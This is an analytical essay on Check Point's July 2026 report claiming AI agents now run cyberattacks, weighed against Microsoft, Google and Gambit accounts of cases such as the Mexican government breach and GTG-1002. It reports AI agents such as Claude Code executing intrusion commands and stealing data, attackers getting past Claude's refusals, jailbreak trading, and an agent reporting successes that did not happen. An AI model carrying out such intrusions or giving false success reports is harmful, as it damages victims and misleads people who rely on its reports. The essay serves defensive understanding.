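# Check Point's July 2026 report that AI now runs cyberattack operations

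## The report and the terms needed to read it

Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) is a 55-page review of AI and computer security. It covers how attackers use AI, attack AI systems and forge identities, and how companies leak data through the AI tools their staff use. Its main claim is that AI now does the hands-on work inside live intrusions, as well as helping attackers prepare. Check Point Research is the research team of Check Point Software Technologies, an Israeli security company. The company announced the report on 13 July 2026 in a press release, *AI Has Crossed from Assistant to Operator* (2026). Check Point Research published a web summary under the same title as the report on 14 July.

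Gil Shwed, Marius Nacht and Shlomo Kramer founded Check Point in 1993. Its first product was a firewall, a filter between a company's network and the internet that blocks unwanted traffic. It still sells firewalls, along with protection for email, cloud services, computers and phones, and it counts more than 100,000 organisations as customers. In 2025 it had revenue of about $2.7 billion and 6,825 employees. It has been buying startups that make security tools for AI systems, including Lakera, whose software protects AI applications while they run. In July 2026, the month of the report, Check Point announced a firewall feature that inspects what employees send to AI services and limits what AI agents can reach.

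Check Point's income depends partly on those newer products. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Check Point Q3 2026* (2026), revenue for July to September 2026 slipped to $669.8 million. Security subscriptions rose 11% to $338.6 million, partly on demand for AI security products, while sales of products and licences and income from maintenance both fell. Check Point therefore earns money when companies worry about the dangers it describes, as do most firms that publish on cyberattacks. That is a good reason to ask where each figure comes from, though not a reason to disbelieve it.

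### What the report contains and where it comes from

Lotem Finkelstein, vice president of Check Point Research, wrote the introduction. Four chapters of findings follow, then a chapter that presents Check Point's products. Fred Streefland, a security executive at the company, closes the report with recommendations for chief information security officers (CISOs), the people who are responsible for an organisation's security.

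Much of the report's material comes from other security firms, AI companies, academics, police forces and the press, and Check Point links to these sources page by page. Finkelstein, however, describes the findings as resting on Check Point's own incidents, case studies and telemetry (measurements that installed products send back to their maker).

| Chapter | Check Point's own material | Material from others |
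|---|---|---|
| AI-powered attacks | A study of VoidLink, malicious software that one developer built with AI; a study of an extortion gang's messages | All five cases in the passage on AI as a "live attack operator" |
| Attacks on AI systems | Counts of malicious prompts; flaws in the coding tool Claude Code; checks of add-ons for AI agents | A scan of 1.2 billion web addresses for hidden instructions; reports on self-spreading malware |
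| Forged identity | A study of one investment scam that surrounded victims with AI-generated people | Police and court cases; an experiment on recognising AI-generated faces |
| Data leakage | Counts of risky prompts that employees sent to AI services; a flaw in ChatGPT | Reports of leaks at companies that make AI apps |

The claim about live intrusions depends on outside sources. In the introduction, Finkelstein writes "We documented intrusions" and describes thousands of commands over dozens of sessions with little human direction. Those numbers fit the breach of nine Mexican government agencies, for which Check Point links to a technical report by the security firm Gambit. In the press release, Check Point credits "industry reports" for the same case. For the other four cases, it links to the AI company Anthropic, the security firm Sysdig, the DFIR Report (a site that publishes detailed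 accounts of intrusions) and a security blog. The whole passage takes up less than two of the report's 55 pages.

Check Point selected and summarised the cases but did not confirm them independently. This does not make the cases doubtful, but Anthropic's account of an attack and Check Point's summary of it count as one piece of evidence.

Check Point's own measurements are strongest on the prompts that employees and AI applications send, not on cyberattack operations. The data comes from the company's products, so it describes Check Point's customers rather than companies in general. The report has no chapter on methods, and Check Point does not state how many organisations or prompts its percentages are based on. Several findings on attacks against AI systems come from Lakera, a business Check Point had only recently bought, and link to Lakera's blog.

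### One intrusion, step by step

Suppose a freight company has a website where customers book shipments, and it keeps their names and invoices in a database on a separate machine. An attacker, the person or group behind an intrusion, wants the database.

The attacker examines the company's systems on the internet and finds that the booking site uses an old program with a known flaw. The attacker then takes over the web server with an exploit, which is code or a method that uses such a flaw to gain access or control. The database is elsewhere, but an administrator has left a password on the server that gives access to a second machine. From there the attacker reaches the database and copies it. This sequence of scouting, break-in, movement through the network and theft is called the attack chain.

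The maker of the booking program had announced the flaw and issued a fix some days earlier, but the freight company had not yet installed it. The patch window is the time defenders have between the disclosure of a flaw and its use by attackers. If the maker had not known about the flaw, or had not yet produced a fix, the flaw would have been a zero-day, and no administrator could have closed it with an update.

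A chatbot could help at each of these stages without touching the freight company's machines. The attacker describes the web server, asks what to try, and reads the chatbot's answer. The attacker then types something, gets an error message, and asks the chatbot what it means. The attacker carries out every action against the company, so the attack moves only as fast as a person can read and type.

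An agent is a language model connected to tools, which carries out a series of steps towards a goal and reacts to the results. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, is an agent that appears in several of the cases Check Point cites. Its most important tool for an attack is the ability to run commands on a computer. For example, an attacker might type a single message asking which other machines a web server can reach. The model produces a command, and the software around the model runs it and returns the output to the model as new text. The model then produces another command based on that output, and the loop continues until the model returns an answer or the attacker interrupts. The agent might take eight rounds, working around three failures, before it gives the attacker a list of four machines.

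The message the attacker typed is an instruction, which many sources call a prompt. Each action the computer carried out is a command. In this example, one instruction led to eight commands. Reports on AI and hacking often give such ratios, but they don't show how many of the decisions the agent made. With the same one-to-eight ratio, an attacker could ask for a list of machines and then decide what to do next, ask for the customer database and leave nearly all the decisions to the agent, or write out all eight commands in order for the agent to type.

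A session is one continuous run of work with an AI tool. An attacker who closes the program on Monday night and starts again on Tuesday has used two sessions. Coding agents such as Claude Code read certain files at the start of every session and treat the text in them as standing instructions. An attacker can write such a file once and steer every later session with it, so a count of typed instructions can understate how much a person contributed.

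Check Point Research reports 1,088 typed instructions, 5,317 commands and 34 sessions for the Mexican breach, or about five commands per instruction and 32 instructions per session on average. The press release gives the numbers of commands and sessions but omits the number of instructions, the only one of the three that measures what a person did.

Check Point uses "operator" to mean an AI agent that does the hands-on work inside a live intrusion. The word can mislead because Check Point also uses it for people. The "single operator" who breached the Mexican agencies, for example, was a person using two AI tools.

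Someone at the freight company notices the theft and calls in investigators. They find the internet address the attacker connected from and a file the attacker left on the server. From the file they compute a fingerprint, a short code that identifies any copy of that file. Technical traces like these are called indicators of compromise. If the investigators publish them, other companies can search their own records for the same attacker, and outsiders can use them to check the investigators' account.

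Indicators of compromise are much less useful for showing that AI was involved. The freight company's logs contain the same command whether a person or an agent issued it, although very fast or oddly regular activity may offer a hint. The clear evidence is the session record containing the attacker's instructions, which is on the attacker's computer or with the AI provider. Finkelstein likewise reports that in most of the cases in the introduction, the attacker's own mistakes or the provider's monitoring revealed AI's role, rather than anything the victim had in place.

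### The starting point in 2025

The 2026 report is the second in a series, and Check Point measures the change against the first, Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2025* (2025). The page that introduced the first report on 30 April 2025, Check Point Research's *Exploring the State of AI in Cyber Security* (2025), lists that report's sources as criminal forums on the dark web, data from a Check Point product that monitors employees' use of AI, and the experience of the company's researchers.

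Much of the 2025 evidence on attackers consists of what criminals advertised and told each other. Sellers offered telephone systems that conduct scam calls with a synthetic voice for about $20,000, including training and support. Forum members traded ways of getting ChatGPT past its safety rules, and one had used it to improve code that extracts passwords from Windows logs. The leader of FunkSec, an extortion group, said that AI powered at least 20% of the group's operations. Such evidence is better for learning what criminals wanted and claimed than for learning what worked. Check Point itself found that the AI text recognition advertised by the maker of one password-stealing program was older machine-learning technology. It judged that malware written by AI was still at an early stage.

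The 2025 edition reported AI services in at least 51% of company networks each month and classed one prompt in 80 as carrying a high risk of leaking sensitive data.

Agents that carry out technical work appear in the 2025 edition chiefly as tools for security researchers. In one imagined workflow, a researcher asks an AI to download a router's software, list the programs that other computers can reach over the network, and test one of them for flaws. The researcher picks the target and checks the results along the way. Check Point wrote that most of the technology already existed and that the main obstacle was joining it into one accurate workflow. The edition describes no intrusion in which an agent executed the commands.

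*AI Security Report 2025* (2025), Check Point's blog post on the first edition, already described AI as in use across the entire life cycle of an attack. The first edition cited Google's finding that state-backed groups had used its Gemini model for tasks ranging from scouting to automating data theft. Check Point's 2026 statement that AI plays a role in nearly every stage therefore repeats an earlier finding. The new part concerns who executes the commands, which is the difference between the chatbot and the agent in the freight company's case.

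Finkelstein writes in the introduction to the 2026 report, "A year ago, we described AI as a force multiplier". This is a military term for anything that lets the same troops achieve more. Here it means that AI made existing techniques faster, cheaper and easier to use. That is a fair summary of the 2025 edition, whose introduction describes gains in "efficiency, scale, and impact". The phrase itself is a heading in a separate, broader annual publication, Check Point Research's *Cyber Security Report 2026*, published on 28 January 2026, and does not appear in the 2025 edition.

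In January, less than six months before it announced that AI had become an operator, Check Point was still calling AI a force multiplier. Anthropic had by then disclosed the espionage campaign that the July report puts first among its examples of AI at work inside intrusions. The January publication covered all of 2025, and one case from November may not have seemed enough to change the overall picture. Even so, Check Point probably changed the label partly because it reinterpreted evidence it already had. The rest of the change must be due to cases that became public in 2026, above all the Mexican breach.

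## Check Point's case that AI now runs attacks

Check Point's researchers came to this view in the spring of 2026. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (2026), published on 29 March, reported only "early signs" that AI was becoming a working part of live attacks. Its main example was a tool rather than an intrusion: RAPTOR, which is free, comes from legitimate security researchers, and turns Claude Code into an agent for finding flaws and writing exploits. In April, outside researchers published accounts of the Mexican breach and of Bissa Scanner, a criminal campaign that harvested login details on a large scale. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026), published on 26 May, made nearly the whole argument of the July report.

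The argument runs as follows:

1. In live intrusions, AI has executed thousands of commands with little human direction between steps.
2. The practice has spread from a state-linked group to ordinary criminals.
3. One person can now do what used to take a skilled team.
4. Defenders can therefore no longer assume that a human sets the pace of an attack.

### The cases behind the argument

Check Point Research cites four cases of attackers using AI during intrusions. In the Mexican breach, one attacker's AI tools executed 5,317 commands. In GTG-1002, the Chinese-linked espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, Claude Code reportedly did 80–90% of the tactical work against about 30 organisations. In an incident that Sysdig described, an AI agent moved through a victim's systems and stole a database in less than an hour. In the fourth case, attackers used DeepSeek and Claude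 to compromise FortiGate firewalls around the world.

Check Point also cites Anthropic's analysis of misuse of its models, which found attackers using AI less to get into networks and more to work inside them. This supports Check Point's argument because working inside an unfamiliar network takes many small decisions, each based on the previous result, and an agent has its biggest advantage over a chatbot in this kind of work.

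To show that AI-run attacks have spread to criminals, Check Point sets GTG-1002 beside the Mexican breach, whose attacker it describes as financially motivated, and adds Bissa Scanner. In May, Check Point Research noted that Claude Code had appeared independently in state and criminal operations, and called this "operational consensus, not coincidence". That is a lot to conclude from so few cases. In Bissa Scanner, AI did not carry out the break-ins, and the July report does not specify whether criminals or a state were behind the FortiGate attacks or the database theft. The Mexican breach is therefore the only clear case of a criminal using AI to run an attack. It proves that a criminal can do this with a commercial product, but not how many do. Check Point has since offered broader evidence. Its *Inside ARTEX* (2026) counts 2,557 systems that had hosted a tool that lets attackers set an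 objective and leave agents to pursue it.

The Mexican breach is also the main evidence that one person can replace a team, since a lone attacker got into nine agencies and exposed roughly 400 million records. Check Point's other example is VoidLink, which one developer finished in under a week. Check Point's researchers first thought several people had spent months on it. VoidLink is evidence about how attacks are prepared, though, not about who runs them. Check Point Research also stressed in March that the developer had deep security knowledge and worked in a disciplined way, so AI took the place of the developer's colleagues but didn't supply the expertise.

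A better example of AI helping people with little skill is EvilTokens, a service that rents out tools for email fraud. Its built-in language models search a stolen mailbox for payment details and draft a scam message in the victim's writing style. The seller has already dealt with the models' safety rules, so the buyer doesn't need to know anything about AI. But EvilTokens automates one fixed kind of fraud, a narrower task than finding a way through a government network.

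### Why pace matters

In the press release, Check Point (2026) quotes Finkelstein as saying that "defenders can no longer assume a human is setting the pace". Suppose the freight company's security team needs three hours to notice an alert, judge it and disconnect a machine. That is quick enough if an attacker needs a day to get from the web server to the database, but if an agent can do it in 50 minutes, the team will be too late to prevent the theft, even if it makes no mistakes.

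Of the cases, the database theft that took under an hour is the best evidence for this. The Mexican breach is weaker evidence than its large numbers suggest. It lasted about seven weeks, so its 5,317 commands average roughly 100 a day, which a person could type. The AI may well have worked in fast bursts, but the total number of commands is not evidence of that.

Adam Ely, who heads AI security at Check Point, says security teams report that agents are so fast that "the damage is already done" by the time anyone knows about them (Mousicos, 2026, *AI Is Running Cyber Attacks, Says Report*). Ely named no incident, so this is a second-hand impression from a company that sells a remedy.

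Check Point's practical warning about pace can be right even if its larger claims about AI running operations are wrong. An attacker could choose every target, read every result and approve every stage, and the freight company would still face a burst of commands at machine speed after each instruction. The defenders' time to respond to each burst would depend on the agent's speed, even though the attacker controlled how long the whole campaign lasted.

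Finkelstein advises defending "at machine speed rather than human speed". In the chapter on its products, Check Point goes further, saying that protection against such attacks requires a product it sells, a prevention engine powered by a frontier AI model. The cases support a need for faster defence, but none tests whether such an engine would have stopped the attacker.

### What the report concedes

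Check Point Research qualifies its argument in several places. It describes the attack techniques as "mostly familiar" and says the change is in speed, cost and the expertise an attacker needs. This barely weakens the argument, since a known technique can still succeed if it is used before defenders respond. It does suggest that defenders need to take familiar measures sooner and may not need new kinds of defence.

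Check Point makes a more damaging concession about skill, writing that AI makes a skilled attacker faster but "doesn't replace the judgment a human still needs to use the tool effectively". The sentence comes just before the cases of live intrusion, in a passage on the scripts and utilities that attackers build with AI, so it may not have been meant to cover agents inside a network. But the report never exempts them. It also quotes the administrator of The Gentlemen, an extortion group, who built a management tool in three days with AI and still warned other members, "you still need to understand what you are doing."

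Two of the cited campaigns also come with caveats. In Bissa Scanner, AI stayed "one step back from exploitation". The attacker used it to read and improve the scanning software and to pick out the most valuable access. Check Point notes that Anthropic released no indicators of compromise for GTG-1002, which limited independent checking. In the May digest, Check Point went further and wrote that independent researchers disputed the disclosure for that reason.

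Check Point describes AI as handling the operational work "between check-ins", so even its language about pace implies that a person is involved.

### A weak reading and a strong one

"AI runs attacks" can be read in a weak or a strong sense. In the weak sense, AI executes most of the steps, but a person may still pick the targets, keep typing instructions and decide what each result means. In the strong sense, AI runs the whole operation, with a person at most setting a goal and the agent working out how to reach it. If the freight company's attacker stopped answering messages halfway through, the attack would stall in the weak sense and continue in the strong one.

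The cases in the report mostly support the weak reading. The 80–90% figure for GTG-1002 is a share of tactical work, not of decisions, and the Mexican attacker typed 1,088 instructions. The database theft comes closest to the strong reading because Check Point presents it as a sign that AI "now makes real-time operational decisions", but the description covers only what happened after the break-in.

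Finkelstein's introduction is worded more strongly than the cases, but still with some care. The statement that AI "ran exploitation workflows autonomously" describes parts of an attack, and an agent can be autonomous within one part while a person decides which part comes next. Finkelstein also calls AI the "primary operator" in breaches of government agencies, which suggests the strong reading but doesn't exclude a human role. Check Point makes stronger claims on most points in the texts promoting the report.

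| Subject | In the report | In the promotional texts |
|---|---|---|
| What AI does | "ran exploitation workflows autonomously" | "it now runs the operation" (Check Point Research, web summary); "running operations as a sole operation" (Finkelstein, press release) |
| Where AI plays a part | "nearly every stage" of the attack chain | "every stage" (press release) |
| The expertise barrier | "compressing steadily" | "disappearing" (Finkelstein, press release) |
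| Human direction | "minimal" | "minimal" without qualification in the opening paragraph, "minimal" only "between steps" in the list of findings (press release) |

The words "between steps", which the press release uses only in its list of findings, make the claim narrower and more accurate, so not all of the drift is toward a broader claim. The web summary's statement that AI does "the hands-on work inside live intrusions" is also careful and fits the weak reading well.

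Finkelstein says AI "is now running operations as a sole operation, that once required a skilled team". "Sole operation" is ambiguous. It could mean that one person with AI now does a team's work, which is the third step of the argument, or that AI acts alone, which is the strong reading. The mention of a skilled team makes the first meaning plausible, but many readers will take it to mean the second.

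Check Point also changed how it described the Mexican breach, although it relied on Gambit's investigation throughout. In the May digest, it called Claude Code an "interactive exploitation assistant" that helped the attacker gain access and write exploits. In *AI Attacks Are No Longer Experimental*, its blog post on that digest, it wrote that "the attacker ran the entire operation", with AI as its "operational core". Its blog post on the July report contains its clearest statement of the strong reading: "The human set the architecture in motion. The AI ran the operation". Check Point did not explain in that post why it now said the AI, rather than the attacker, ran the operation.

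### How the press retold it

Mousicos, writing for the technology site Tech.co on 17 July, took the strong reading furthest, describing AI as "operating entire cyber attacks" and "in charge of running whole operations". A few paragraphs later, the same article describes a human attacker who breached the Mexican agencies by running two commercial tools. Check Point's report does not contain the first phrase, though the web summary that Mousicos links to comes close to it.

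The trade site IT Brief was more careful. The headline of Lagonsin (2026), *AI now runs parts of cyber attacks, Check Point says*, limits the claim to "parts" of attacks, and the article describes AI carrying out steps in an intrusion. This weak reading matches the report's cases better than Check Point's own publicity does. Yet Lagonsin quotes Finkelstein as saying AI runs operations "as a sole operator", which clearly supports the strong reading, where the press release has the ambiguous "sole operation". Check Point may have sent out a corrected text, or an editor may have tidied an awkward phrase.

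*AI crosses from assistant to operator in cyberattacks* (Davison, 2026), published on the South African site IT-Online, largely repeats the press release and adds a comment from Check Point's security evangelist for Africa. It also copies an unclear sentence about the Mexican breach, which makes it seem that the 5,317 commands were used to analyze stolen data. Check Point's blog post attributes the live exploitation across all 34 sessions to Claude Code and the data analysis to GPT-4.1.

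Other outlets fell between these versions. Help Net Security's *AI used to help plan the break-in, now it’s doing the break-in* (2026) quotes Finkelstein without the "sole operation" sentence, but its headline places AI's new role in the break-in itself, where Anthropic's analysis found attackers relying on AI less. THE Journal's *Check Point Researchers* (2026), published in August, describes AI as only "beginning to operate" inside real attacks and includes the warning from The Gentlemen. None of the five articles adds a case of its own, so they spread Check Point's claim without adding evidence for it.

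## The case that people still direct the attacks

Microsoft's threat researchers concluded in *AI as tradecraft*, published on 6 March 2026, that attackers were using AI mainly as an assistant, to speed up and widen attacks that people still plan, steer and correct. Check Point announced four months later that AI had become an operator. According to Microsoft, most malicious use consists of producing text, code or media. Attackers use AI to draft scam emails, translate, summarise stolen data and debug malware. Microsoft calls AI a "force multiplier" for these uses, a label Check Point gave up in July, and says that people "retain control over objectives, targeting, and deployment decisions".

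Microsoft likewise says that attackers inside a victim's network mostly use AI as a research assistant, to help them pick out valuable machines, understand unfamiliar software and interpret error messages. When they move from one machine to another, AI speeds up their decisions "rather than automating movement itself".

Microsoft had seen attackers experiment with agents but not use them on a large scale, and it gives unreliability and operational risk as the main reasons. A wrong command from an agent inside the freight company's network might crash the web server and alert the staff, and the attacker could lose access, whereas a wrong answer from a chatbot may waste a few minutes. Attackers who want to keep their access therefore have a reason to check each step.

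The post is limited as evidence about intrusions because its main examples are North Korean groups, which Microsoft calls Jasper Sleet and Coral Sleet, and their schemes to get people hired for remote IT jobs under false identities. Employers give these workers laptops and passwords, so they have little need for an agent that breaks into servers. One finding also favours Check Point. Coral Sleet used agents in what Microsoft calls a "fully AI-enabled workflow", which included building fake company websites, setting up servers, and testing and deploying malicious programs. Most of that is preparation, but it goes well beyond asking a chatbot for advice.

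Microsoft's position moved closer to Check Point's during the year. On 2 April, Microsoft wrote in *Threat actor abuse of AI accelerates from tool to cyberattack surface* (2026) that attackers were building AI into scouting, malware development and their work inside networks. That spring, Microsoft (2026) also said that the barrier to launching sophisticated attacks "has collapsed", a stronger claim than Check Point's "compressing steadily".

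By October, Microsoft had gone further, writing in its annual Digital Defense Report that agents were "beginning to automate more of the attack lifecycle" (Microsoft, 2026). Coker (2026), in *Microsoft: AI Cuts Post-Compromise Attack Time to Minutes*, reports that with AI, attackers needed minutes rather than days to find passwords, move between machines and remove data. Skilled attackers' campaigns now needed only "limited intervention" from people, and some attackers were starting to move to full autonomy. Microsoft still said that "none of these represent new attack methods". Its October position is close to the weak reading of Check Point's claim.

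### How Google's assessment changed during 2026

The Google Threat Intelligence Group tracks hacking groups, using Google's investigations of intrusions and its records of how people misuse its Gemini models. Its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on 12 February, reported that no state-backed hacking group had achieved "breakthrough capabilities" with AI. Attackers showed interest in agents, and someone was advertising a tool that supposedly created them, but Google had no evidence of such capabilities in real use. SiliconANGLE (2026) summarized Google's position: AI augments human attackers rather than replacing them.

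Anthropic had disclosed GTG-1002, an espionage campaign that used Claude, three months earlier. Google's statement doesn't contradict that disclosure, because a company can only report the activity it is able to observe, and Google mainly sees what people do with Gemini.

The May edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* makes the most precise case that people still direct the attacks. It says attackers still used language models mostly for research and troubleshooting, which freed them to concentrate on strategy. But in the more advanced cases, the model had become "an active participant in the offensive chain" and could make tactical decisions. In one case, an attacker with suspected links to China used two agent tools, Hexstrike and Strix, against a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian security platform. Hexstrike kept a running record of the systems it had found and switched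 between scanning programs based on its own reasoning. Strix looked for flaws and confirmed them. Google describes only scouting and testing in this case, so it does not show an agent running an intrusion.

In September, Google published a case in which attackers took over a cloud resource and stole login details on a large scale with the help of agents in under six hours. But SecurityBrief Asia reports that Google's research described an incremental shift rather than a sudden jump to fully autonomous attacks.

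Two months later, Google announced something close to that jump in the November edition of the *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, subtitled "Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold". *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reports that Google's analysts believe they found the first attack that AI ran from start to finish. The system, which Google calls exploit_agent, compares software before and after a security update, works out which flaw the update fixed, writes an exploit and uses it.

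This case supports Check Point more strongly than most of those in the July report, and it means the view that people direct the attacks no longer holds for every attack. But that view still holds in part. Otto quotes Google as saying that attackers automated the discovery and exploitation of flaws "without a human in the loop", but those are the early stages of an intrusion. Someone also had to set up the system and give it access to AI models. *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* (Matthews, 2026) adds that stolen data on the attackers' server suggested a particular interest in French media, entertainment and education websites, and a person may well have chosen those sectors.

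Google's chief analyst, John Hultquist, told Matthews that attackers are mostly "still going after known, unfixed issues, just with much greater speed and scale". Microsoft made a similar statement in October, and Check Point itself describes the techniques as "mostly familiar". All three companies therefore agree that AI has so far changed the pace of attacks more than the methods.

In its 2025 assessment, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government agency that advises on computer security, forecast that fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks were "unlikely to 2027". It also considered it highly likely that skilled attackers would use AI-based automation by then to avoid detection and work on a larger scale. Google's November finding casts some doubt on the forecast but doesn't clearly refute it, because the forecast covers only "advanced" attacks. The exploit_agent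 system attacks flaws for which a fix already exists, and according to Otto it leaves conspicuous traces, so a skilled spy trying to stay hidden in a government network for a year would need something better.

### Thin evidence and interested firms

Another objection is that outsiders can't tell how much AI is doing, because the public evidence is thin and comes from companies with something to sell. Independent researchers criticized Anthropic's account of GTG-1002 for its thin evidence. SiliconANGLE reported that Ilia Kolochenko, chief executive of the security company ImmuniWeb, was unimpressed even by Google's cautious February report.

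The objection is strongest against the claim of a general shift, which requires evidence of what share of attackers use agents. The July report's four cases of AI at work during intrusions can't show that, however well documented each one is. Google's November announcement has the same gap, since the company did not disclose how many organisations the attackers broke into.

ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* also quotes Hultquist as saying that "we can assume that all threat actors are using AI in some capacity". This broader claim is weaker than it sounds, because it is an assumption and would hold even for an attacker who used AI only to translate emails.

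Some of the evidence also gives reasonable grounds to think that a model wrote the code used in an attack, but doesn't show who ran the attack. In May, Google expressed high confidence that criminals had used AI to find a zero-day and write an exploit for it. It based this on the exploit's code, which had textbook formatting, many explanatory notes and an invented severity score. Microsoft likewise treats emojis and chatty comments in Coral Sleet's malware as signs of AI.

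Trends are even harder to interpret. Coker reports that exploitation of internet-facing applications rose from 15% to 24% of the incidents Microsoft saw, and phishing from 7% to 23%, and links both increases to attackers' use of AI. Over the same period, Microsoft's social engineering category fell from 15% to 7% of incidents. AI should help with that kind of deception too, so either something other than AI explains the figures or the categories have changed.

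The companies reporting these attacks also have a commercial interest in making them sound dramatic. Google's *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026) both announces the November findings and promotes Google AI Threat Defense, a security product built on Gemini. Microsoft's March post ends with a long list of Microsoft products. A company can serve that interest without inventing cases, by publishing its most dramatic ones and describing them in the strongest words it can defend. Google's slogan about an "era of autonomous attacks" is much bolder than Hultquist's remark about known, unfixed issues, just as Check Point's publicity is bolder than its report.

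The vendors can reasonably reply that there may be few public cases partly because such cases are hard to find. Investigators seldom see a session record unless an attacker leaves a server exposed or an AI company examines its own logs, so more careful attackers may go uncounted.

Google's and Microsoft's reports from early 2026 are also evidence against the idea that vendors warn about AI attacks simply to sell products. Both companies had AI security products to sell in February and March, yet both reported that attackers were not using agents at scale. They changed their conclusions as more cases appeared, as honest observers would. Google also has a reason to avoid raising alarm, because it sells Gemini and does not want it seen as a tool for attackers. In the zero-day case, it specifically said that it did not believe Gemini was involved.

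This answer shows that AI-run intrusions are real, but not that they are common. There may be many hidden cases, but the fact that they are hidden isn't evidence of how many there are. Agreement between vendors is weaker evidence than it seems, because they often cite the same incidents. Microsoft's October report, for example, illustrated the move to full autonomy with JadePuffer, a campaign that had already made news in July. This objection therefore applies more to Check Point's claim of a spread from state-linked groups to ordinary criminals than to its claim about any single breach.

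### Where the views part

Microsoft, Google and Check Point differ less than their headlines suggest. The remaining disagreements, among them and with their critics, concern five points:

- **Who did what in each attack.** Check Point emphasises the commands AI executed, while Microsoft's March post emphasises the decisions people made. Both descriptions can fit the same intrusion.
- **How investigators know.** Session records settle far more than traces on a victim's machine, and the style of a piece of code shows at most how someone wrote it.
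- **How common such attacks are.** "All threat actors use AI" and "few attackers use agents" can both be true, so any estimate has to specify which use of AI it covers.
- **Whether they need less skill.** On this point Microsoft and Google mostly side with Check Point. The strongest caution is Check Point's own concession about human judgment.
- **Whether they outpace defence.** All three companies say attacks are getting faster. If attackers still depend on known flaws, however, installing fixes sooner would stop many of them, and the question is whether defenders can do so in time.

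Ordinary descriptions of AI and hacking blur who is in charge, as two accounts of the six-hour theft of login details in the Google case show. ITPro writes that attackers used AI agents to compromise the cloud resource and then to plan, build and carry out the campaign, which implies that the agents did the planning. SecurityBrief Asia writes that the attackers themselves planned, built and executed an "agent-enabled" campaign.

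Five questions, put to every case, avoid this problem:

1. Who chose the target?
2. Who chose the next step?
3. Who executed it?
4. Who corrected errors?
5. Who decided what to do with the results?

Suppose the attacker picks the freight company, tells an agent to get its customer database, and later sells the data. The agent finds the administrator's password, decides to try it on the second machine, runs the commands and works around the failures. The answer to the first and last questions is then the attacker, and the answer to the other three is the agent. If the attacker had instead read every result and told the agent each next step, the agent would be the answer only to the third question.

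The weak reading of "AI runs attacks" requires AI to be the answer only to the third question, while the strong reading also requires it to be the answer to the second and fourth, all the way from the break-in to the theft. The fourth question matters especially because Microsoft gave unreliability as one of its main explanations for why attackers had not handed more of the work to agents. If an agent notices and fixes its own mistakes, an attacker has much less reason to keep watching it.

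## The breach of nine Mexican government agencies

The Mexican breach provides the largest numbers in Check Point's argument, and its public record is good enough to answer most of the five questions. Researchers at Gambit Security, an Israeli startup, uncovered the breach while testing new ways to monitor attackers online. They found exposed material that included long conversations between an attacker and Claude, according to The Star's *Hacker used Anthropic’s Claude to steal Mexican data trove* (2026), a Bloomberg story. Gambit published a first account in late February 2026. Eyal Sela, its director of threat intelligence, then wrote a technical report, *The AI-Assisted Breach of Mexico's Government Infrastructure*, which Gambit released on 10 April after a delay that gave the victims more time to respond, according to VPN Central's *AI-assisted breach hit nine Mexican government agencies,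 report says*.

### The agencies and the data

The campaign ran from late December 2025 to mid-February 2026. The victims Gambit named in February included the federal tax authority, the national electoral institute, the state governments of Jalisco, Michoacán and Tamaulipas, Mexico City's civil registry and Monterrey's water utility.

Gambit's two accounts give different numbers of victims. Security Affairs' *Claude code abused to steal 150GB in cyberattack on Mexican agencies*, which follows the February account, reports ten agencies and a financial institution, while Gambit's April report gives nine agencies. *Hackers Used Claude Code to Develop Attack Tools* (2026), from Thailand's computer emergency response team (ThaiCERT), includes the financial institution among the ten, which leaves nine agencies and probably explains the difference. If Security Affairs reported the February account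 correctly, Gambit must have dropped an agency between February and April. Nine is the better figure in either case, because Gambit had done more work by April.

The number of stolen records varies much more. Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* quotes Sela as listing 195 million identities with tax records, 15.5 million vehicle records and nearly 5.9 million property records. The quoted passage also lists "295 civil records" of births, deaths and marriages, where the word "million" is almost certainly missing.

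The figure of 195 million covers only the tax authority, while the figure of roughly 400 million is Check Point's total for the whole breach. That total may be too low. If Sela did mean 295 million civil records, those and the tax records alone add up to 490 million. All these figures count records rather than people. Mexico has about 130 million inhabitants, so the databases must also contain companies, dead people or several entries for the same person.

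It is less clear how much of this data the attacker copied. Gambit's February figure was 150 gigabytes, or about 375 bytes (roughly 60 words) for each of 400 million records. That is enough for a name, an address and a tax number but not for a detailed tax file. The attacker may have compressed the files, or Gambit may have found more after February. SOCRadar also mentions tools the attacker built to query government data live, which would give access to records without copying them.

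### How investigators know

Gambit examined servers the attacker controlled and recovered conversations with Claude, more than 400 attack scripts and thousands of AI-written reports about the victims' machines. The conversations are session records, the clearest kind of evidence of what AI did.

Session records can be wrong, though, because an agent sometimes reports a success that didn't happen. Anyone who counts victims or records from its reports will repeat the error. Gambit seems aware of this problem. *AI Agents Are Hacking Online Retailers for $25 a Company* (Sela, 2026), written about a different campaign in September, lists the AI's claims separately from direct evidence such as the stolen files.

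The best outside check comes from the security company Trend Micro, which had been tracking the same attacker under another name. Its researchers report in *Vibe Hacking* that they found a server the attacker had left unsecured and read the conversations on it. They then used indicators of compromise from a published report, evidently Gambit's, to confirm that both companies were investigating the same attacker. Outsiders could not check Anthropic's account of GTG-1002 this way. Because Trend Micro and Gambit both relied on what the attacker left behind, their agreement is better evidence of how the attacker worked than of how much data the agencies lost.

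### Two models and a person

Trend Micro describes how the attacker gained a foothold on an internet-facing server and had Claude Code set up a hidden connection through it to machines further inside the network. The server gave access to those machines, just as the freight company's web server gave access to its database. Claude Code then searched logs and configuration files for passwords, scanned the internal network, wrote scripts as needed, looked through databases and downloaded copies.

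GPT-4.1 analysed the stolen data. According to Live Science, a 17,550-line program sent the model data from 305 internal servers, and the model produced 2,597 reports. Curtis Simpson, Gambit's chief strategy officer, told Bloomberg that the reports included plans for the "human operator", with the internal machines to attack next and the passwords to use. The attacker then used these reports to give Claude new tasks. Claude refused some requests at the start and throughout the campaign, but the attacker got past enough refusals to continue.

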